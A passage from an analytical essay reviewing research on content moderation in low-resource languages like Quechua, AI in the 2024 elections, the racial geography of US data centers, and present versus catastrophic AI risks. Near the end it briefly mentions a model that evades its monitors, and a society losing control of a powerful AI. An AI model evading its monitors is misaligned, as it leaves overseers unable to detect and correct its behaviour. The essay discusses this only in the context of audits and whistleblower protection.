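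Even 5.9% may be too high. Nearly all of those flags were for "misogynistic threats," and most of the comments in that category asked where the woman lived or was. Such questions from a stranger can be frightening, but some of the people asking may just have been fans. In validation tests, 71% of the comments that the model labelled as misogynistic threats belonged in that category, compared with 43% for hate speech. Thakur's classifier had much the same weakness as the platforms' tools, and he acknowledges its limits in Quechua.

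Neither study measures how well the best models of 2025 and 2026 handle these languages. Elswah and colleagues cite a 2023 paper for the claim that language models perform poorly in low-resource languages. Thakur's classifier is a version of XLM-RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. He used a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to help write his code, but not to classify the comments.

The best current models almost certainly read all four languages better than 2023 models did, but they may not read them as well as English. Researchers could partly test this cheaply by running a current model on Thakur's 8,746 Quechua comments and asking Quechua speakers to check a sample. A good result wouldn't show that users get equally good moderation, since platforms may run smaller, cheaper models on billions of posts.

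### Staff cuts, looser rules and pressure on researchers

Platforms also need staff to choose these tools and check their results, and by 2023 they were cutting those teams. Dean Jackson, William Adler, Danielle Dougall and Samir Jain interviewed 31 people, including current and former tech company employees, for CDT's report *Seismic Shifts* (2023). CDT doesn't list Thakur as an author or contributor.

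Their interviewees said that platforms had been inconsistent and sometimes unresponsive before the layoffs, and had since gotten worse. Outside groups had often depended on personal contacts at the companies, and many of those people had left. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of research centers, had reported false election claims to platforms through a shared ticketing system, which relied on company staff to read the tickets.

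Researchers were also under political pressure. Members of Congress subpoenaed leading figures in the field, and some researchers faced harassment or legal threats. In Missouri v. Biden, a lawsuit over alleged government censorship, a federal judge issued an injunction restricting officials' contacts with platforms and, at first, with prominent disinformation researchers. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, but Jackson and colleagues had already found that the injunction was discouraging officials from working with outside groups. Many people refused to be interviewed for the report, some apparently because they feared the consequences.

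Most platforms gave outsiders little access to data, which made it harder to compare small groups of users, as Thakur does. Jackson and colleagues predicted that the 2024 election would be the most vulnerable to political disinformation in eight years. Their interviews are good evidence that researchers had lost contacts and data, but the interviews can't show how much more false information reached voters as a result.

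The Foundation for Freedom Online, a partisan critic of this work, called the report a blueprint for bringing back "2020-style election censorship." Jackson and colleagues had written that no credible evidence showed these groups using their law enforcement contacts for partisan purposes. They recommended that platforms rebuild their safety teams and give researchers more data, and that advocates focus on the few accounts that spread the most false information instead of on individual posts.

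In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the US and loosened its hate speech rules. The advocacy group Politics4Her lists the looser rules among several "considerable setbacks" in the regulation of online hate. Thakur suggests that companies like Meta choose race-neutral systems to avoid conservative criticism or to align themselves with the Trump administration. But how strict a rule is doesn't depend on whether it is race-neutral. A company could enforce a strict hate speech rule identically for everyone, or a race-conscious rule that covers only the worst threats.

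### The case for neutral rules, and Thakur's alternatives

Uniform rules have advantages. Company staff told Elswah and colleagues that a single set of rules lets them treat users alike everywhere and makes it easier to resist governments that want to silence critics. The researchers say it's still unclear whether this works. Moderators also found one policy easier to learn than several.

TikTok adapts some rules to local norms, but this can cause problems too. Moderators said TikTok would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. Local rules can also restrict what people say about women's rights or LGBTQ+ issues.

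There is also a case for removing less content. Moderators and software make mistakes, so stricter enforcement usually means more wrongful removals. CDT's own survey gives this some support, since 41% of respondents had had posts removed or restricted, and many suspected political motives. A company that gives some groups extra protection must also decide which groups qualify, and its employees' politics could influence the choice. Thakur would answer that a neutral rule also has political effects, because it leaves existing inequalities in place.

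Much of what Thakur proposes is compatible with neutral rules. He wants companies to invest more in protecting Quechua speakers, work with communities and pay for language research. A company could do all this to enforce one rule equally well in every language. The harder disagreement is over whether the same words should count as a worse violation when the target belongs to a group that faces more abuse. Thakur's criticism of Facebook implies that they sometimes should. He calls for race-conscious moderation, but he doesn't explain in his essay how a platform would choose the groups or how much extra protection they would get.

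Thakur doubts that the largest companies will change, so he also looks for alternatives. One is a decentralized network, in which linked communities each set their own moderation rules. His example is Blacksky, a platform centered on Black communities. The CDT researchers found a related approach at JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that moderates posts according to each country's norms and relies mainly on people instead of software. Its users seemed satisfied, but it has only three million, and the researchers weren't sure the approach would work on a much larger scale.

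Thakur also wants users to have more control over recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts they see. Both ideas could reduce the abuse people see, but they would do less for the candidates he studied. A woman running for Congress has to reach voters outside her own community. She could filter abuse out of her own feed, but a false story about her would still reach voters who hadn't filtered it out of theirs.

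## Generative AI, data centers and the question of which AI risks come first

Generative AI has made false stories about candidates cheaper to produce, because the same tools can write the text, clone the voice and draw the picture. Thakur's election studies don't address this directly. The first uses tweets from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the second sorts posts by how hostile they are, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote them. At CDT's *Future of Speech Online* (2024), a conference held 50 days before the US vote, CDT's president, Alexandra Givens, said that its Elections and Democracy team had tested chatbots and that its research team, which Thakur led, had studied attacks on women of color who run for office. CDT's findings on generative AI therefore come from his colleagues, and he may not agree with all of them.

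### What happened in the 2024 elections

The case that frightened people most was in Slovakia, where someone released fake audio smearing a leading candidate two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. The candidate lost, and Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson (2025) report in *Adaptation and Innovation* that this led to speculation that the recording had changed the result. The timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

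In 2020, the researcher Renée DiResta and her team watched rumors about ballots and voting machines go viral repeatedly. At the CDT conference, she predicted that people would now use AI to make evidence for the same rumors, such as a video of someone tampering with ballots. She thought viewers' belief in it would depend on whether they trusted the person sharing it. She did not expect anything as dramatic as a single deepfake (AI-made or altered audio, images or video of a real person) swinging an election.

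Linzer, who edited the CDT report, counts hundreds of uses of generative AI in the 2024 elections, and many of them weren't deceptive. Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to present the news so that the government couldn't identify and arrest them. Candidates in India made deepfakes of themselves to send voters personalized messages.

Laura Zommer, who runs a fact-checking organization and sits on CDT's advisory council, wrote the report's case study of Mexico. She found that campaigns there used AI less than many had predicted, though fake images and audio affected candidates, particularly in local races. Fact-checkers had more trouble with deepfakes in Spanish because developers build most of the technology for English. Thakur found a similar problem in content moderation. Mexican politicians could also mislead people without AI. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador reportedly made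 more than 100,000 false, misleading or unprovable claims at his morning press conferences in four years.

For *Promise and Peril*, a study of the United States, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 people, including political consultants and companies that sell AI tools to campaigns, half of them before the November 2024 election and half after. There were some serious incidents, including a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice that urged people not to vote in a primary. But many of the threats that experts had feared didn't appear in large volumes, and Jackson and Harper conclude that AI didn't affect the outcomes. Campaigns weren't responsible for most of the misuse. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. OpenAI suspended two of the chatbots, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s returned with another supplier.

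In an email about the study, CDT (2025) told supporters that company policies had helped prevent abuse in 2024, and that these norms were now crumbling while voice and image cloning improved. The Kennedy chatbot shows how weak one company's ban can be. Interviews with 20 insiders also can't establish why something didn't happen. Campaigns may have held back because of company rules, fear of bad publicity, or how recently they had gotten the tools. If they held back mostly because the tools were new to them, 2024 is a poor guide to later elections.

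### Why the effect on votes was small

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people would have overestimated the danger even if better tools had been available. Their main reason is that changing how people vote is very hard. Partisanship often forms early in life, and people tend to update their political views only slightly when they hear something new. A message also has to reach voters who already have far more to read and watch than they have time for, and while AI makes messages cheaper to produce, it does little to make anyone pay attention to them.

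They draw on a large body of experiments. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. Researchers who removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Campaigns and their supporters spend billions of dollars on this kind of persuasion, so a cheaper version is unlikely to transform elections.

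This is a strong argument about advertising, but findings on ads may not carry over to long conversations, because a chatbot, unlike an ad, can answer a voter's objections. Even if a chatbot were more persuasive than an ad, though, a campaign would still face the difficulty of getting voters to talk to it.

Chatbots can also do damage without persuading anyone. A voter who asks for the registration deadline and gets the wrong date may lose the chance to vote. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) examined this risk for voters with disabilities by asking five major chatbots practical questions about voting. According to CDT's summary (2024), the chatbots were likely to spread false information that could keep people from voting.

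That test concerned voters with disabilities, and chatbots may make more or fewer mistakes with other groups, such as people who ask in Spanish. A researcher could apply Thakur's way of measuring harm by asking each chatbot the same questions in several languages and on behalf of voters with different needs, then comparing the error rates.

Simon and Altay worry that talk of AI distracts people from older threats to democracy, including attacks on politicians. Thakur has spent years measuring those attacks, and his 2022 and 2024 studies would matter just as much if no deepfake ever changed an election.

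### The data center study

Thakur's newest work is about data centers. In the Multiracial Democracy Project's *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), released on November 19, he, Samantha Bradshaw and Nirvana Saboorian ask whether US data centers are more likely to be in neighborhoods with more people of color. Redlining was the practice of denying loans and other opportunities to Americans of color, which kept them in particular neighborhoods. According to Gault's *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center* (2026), Thakur and Bradshaw got the idea from reports of data centers polluting Black and Brown communities in Memphis.

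The researchers matched the locations of 5,291 data centers to 81,000 census tracts, small areas that the Census Bureau uses to approximate neighborhoods. They compared tracts within the same state. The odds of hosting a data center were 2.2 times as high in majority-Black tracts as in white ones, 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic tracts and 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian tracts. The disparities persisted when the researchers accounted for population, household income, education, land costs and distance to major transmission lines.

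Odds aren't the same as probability:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

If 2% of the white tracts in a state have a data center, their odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.2 gives 0.0449 for majority-Black tracts, which converts back (0.0449 ÷ 1.0449) to a probability of about 4.3%. The same calculation gives 5.0% for majority-Hispanic tracts and 7.9% for majority-Asian ones. The 2% is an assumption, but the true figure must be low, because even if every data center had a tract to itself, only 6.5% of tracts would have one. So "twice as likely" fairly describes the result for Black neighborhoods, though the great majority of them still have no data center.

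Thakur doubts that developers pick these neighborhoods because of who lives there. He told Gault that the pattern reflects "how embedded race is with all these other factors." He takes a similar view of content moderation, where he looks for unequal results and doesn't need a racist motive to explain them. Aino Halonen, who led a Harvard study of how communities approve data centers, goes further and uses the word "targeting."

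The researchers partly attribute the disparity to developers wanting to be near transmission lines, which power companies often built through Black neighborhoods. That is plausible, but it can't account for the whole pattern, because the disparity remains after the researchers adjust for distance to the lines. Industrial zoning and fiber-optic routes could also contribute. The transmission-line explanation fits the largest ratio, 4.2, least well. Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, has many data centers and a large Asian population, and a few places like it could account for much of that ratio.

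### A study that seems to disagree

Six months earlier, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), a group that included researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*. They found that data centers aren't systematically located in tracts that are poorer or have a higher share of non-white residents. The university's summary, emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers*, repeats this as a key finding.

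Their detailed figures are closer to Thakur's than the summary suggests.

| Data centers opening in | White share of residents | Rural share | Median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2023 | 50% | 8% | $95,216 |
| 2024–2025 | 55% | 22% | $112,908 |
| 2026–2030 (planned) | 60% | 41% | $91,608 |
| Tracts without one | 58% | 22–23% | about $85,700 |

In tracts where data centers opened between 2010 and 2023, 50% of residents were non-Hispanic white, compared with 58% elsewhere. That difference is statistically significant and in the same direction as Thakur's result. For data centers opened in 2024 and 2025, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and for planned data centers it reverses. The claim that there is no systematic pattern holds for the two decades as a whole, but not for most of the data centers that had opened by 2023.

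The methods also differ, because Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues compare simple averages for the whole country, while Thakur and his coauthors compare tracts in the same state and adjust for other differences between them. If developers favor states that are whiter than average but build in the less white parts of those states, a national average could show no gap while a comparison within states would find one. Data centers also tend to be in richer tracts, which are usually whiter, so adjusting for income would probably make the racial gap look larger.

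Simple averages describe who lives near data centers. The adjusted odds are the better test of Thakur's claim about structural racism because they show whether race still predicts a data center when two neighborhoods are otherwise alike. Neither method shows what a neighborhood was like when the developer chose it. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use the 2020 census for every year, so their figures for a data center that opened in 2011 may describe people who arrived later.

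ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) describes a new housing development in Augusta, Georgia, a ten-minute walk from the site of a $2 billion data center that officials first authorized in 2022. Two-thirds of the people who have moved in since then are Black. One of them, Zakiya Mabery, said she would never have bought her house if she had known about the data center.

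### Small city sites and giant rural ones

A count of data centers treats a small one the same as an enormous one. The GW study distinguishes "co-location facilities," which often share a building with network equipment, from the huge sites that companies such as Meta and Google build for themselves. Most of the huge sites are in white rural communities, and Gault points out that these projects also come with promises of money. Meta's $50 billion site in rural Louisiana has raised local sales tax revenue so much that teachers in the area got $50,000 bonuses.

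Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate that data centers that opened from 2010 to 2023 needed 21 megawatts of power on average, compared with around 100 for those opening from 2024 to 2030. If developers build everything they have announced, the typical new host community will be whiter and more rural than earlier ones. They probably won't build all of it, since the announced sites would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times what the consulting firm McKinsey projects for all US data centers that year.

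Other research supports the view that most existing sites are near cities. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5% of 4,283 data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. However, these areas consist of whole counties and include a lot of farmland. The tracts where the data centers are located could still have low population density.

None of these counts measures how much a data center harms its neighbors. EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* comes closer. People living within a mile of the data centers it covers were disproportionately people of color, though usually not poorer than average, and their air had more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot than the national median. But city air is generally dirtier, with or without a data center. To isolate a data center's effect, researchers would need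 pollution readings from before and after it opened, and from similar neighborhoods without one.

Thakur and his coauthors recommend zoning rules written for data centers, more attention to racial equity in community discussions about them, and a racial impact statement before construction. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues find that putting data centers in different places would hardly reduce total pollution. About 97% of the projected growth in carbon emissions comes from building more capacity, and only 3% from where companies put it. This finding is compatible with the recommendations, because Thakur is concerned with who lives with the harms, and a national total doesn't show how those are distributed.

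The two groups agree more about bargaining power. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues worry that small rural governments lack the lawyers and planners to negotiate with large companies. Thakur and Bradshaw told Gault that tech policy should be a negotiation between companies and the communities that use their technology. Halonen's team at Harvard found that communities that got a public hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, while those that didn't were roughly 60% people of color. ABC News reports that communities with a hearing blocked the project 66% of the time, while projects without one went ahead 80% of the time.

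The hearings may not fully explain this, because a town with organized opponents is more likely both to demand a hearing and to stop the project. Still, residents can hardly object to a data center they first hear about after it is approved, and requiring a hearing is an inexpensive remedy that would help rural white towns as well as Black neighborhoods.

### Present harms or future catastrophe

The data center study appeared during a larger debate about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day* (Mollenkamp and Amistoso, 2026) contrasts that debate with the pollution that many Black and Brown communities say they face now. Thakur's research concerns present harms. He has studied abuse that candidates received, posts that platforms removed or left up, and now the sites of data centers. Platforms or local governments could act on his recommendations this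 year. These choices show which problems he thinks other researchers have neglected. They don't show whether he dismisses the risks of superintelligence or what he thinks about a pause in AI development.

Thakur's current colleague Spencer Overton, who directs the Multiracial Democracy Project, led a panel discussion published in *Exploring the Intersection of Information Integrity, Race, and US Elections* (Hendrix, 2024). Thakur wasn't on the panel. Overton said he was concerned about the latest deepfake of Biden, but more concerned about how AI would affect longer trends, such as the growing racial divide in American politics. He also argued that AI models learn the most common patterns in their data, and so may work less well for voters who speak Spanish, Asian or Native American languages, or some dialects of English. Another panelist, the media researcher Danielle Brown, said that "we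 have a whole lot of old problems that we never fixed," and that new technology makes them worse.

Brown's point is the best reason to start with present harms. If AI amplifies existing discrimination, each year of delay makes that discrimination harder to undo. It is also possible to test whether work on these harms is succeeding. A platform that changes how it moderates Quechua can check a few months later whether users see less abuse, but nobody can run that kind of test on a plan to prevent human extinction. The people harmed now also often have the least say, judging by the figures on public hearings.

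People who fear a catastrophe reply that a biased classifier can be retrained, but a society that has lost control of a very powerful AI system may not get a second chance. Communities of color would suffer too, probably with fewer resources to protect themselves. On this view, present harms are easy to measure, which is a reason to trust the research on them but not to think they are the biggest harms. Thakur, for example, counts things that have happened and compares them by group, which he can't do for an event that hasn't happened yet.

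Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny will want money and attention to go to people who are being harmed now, while someone who puts it at 10% within a decade will find that hard to accept, however good the evidence on present harms. Studies of online abuse or data centers can't settle who is right, and neither can evidence that people overestimated the effect of deepfakes in 2024. Simon and Altay's argument is based on how voters behave, which has little bearing on whether companies can control a much more capable system.

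The two sides want some of the same things. Both depend on companies that know much more about their systems than outsiders do. The discussion Hendrix published includes a call to protect whistleblowers, which would help both an employee who finds racial bias and one who finds that a model has evaded its monitors. Linzer and colleagues want companies to give researchers more data, and studied public databases of AI incidents, which could record both kinds of failure.

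But an audit finds only the problems it is designed to look for. Checking whether a platform misses abuse in Quechua requires a sample of posts and people who speak the language. Checking whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon requires access to the model before its release, and different experts. A law that requires only "an audit" could leave either group with nothing useful, so its drafters would have to specify and fund both kinds of test. Some remedies for one group's concerns do little for the other's. A racial impact statement doesn't make a model controllable, and a limit on training more powerful models wouldn't get Mabery a hearing on the data center near her house.
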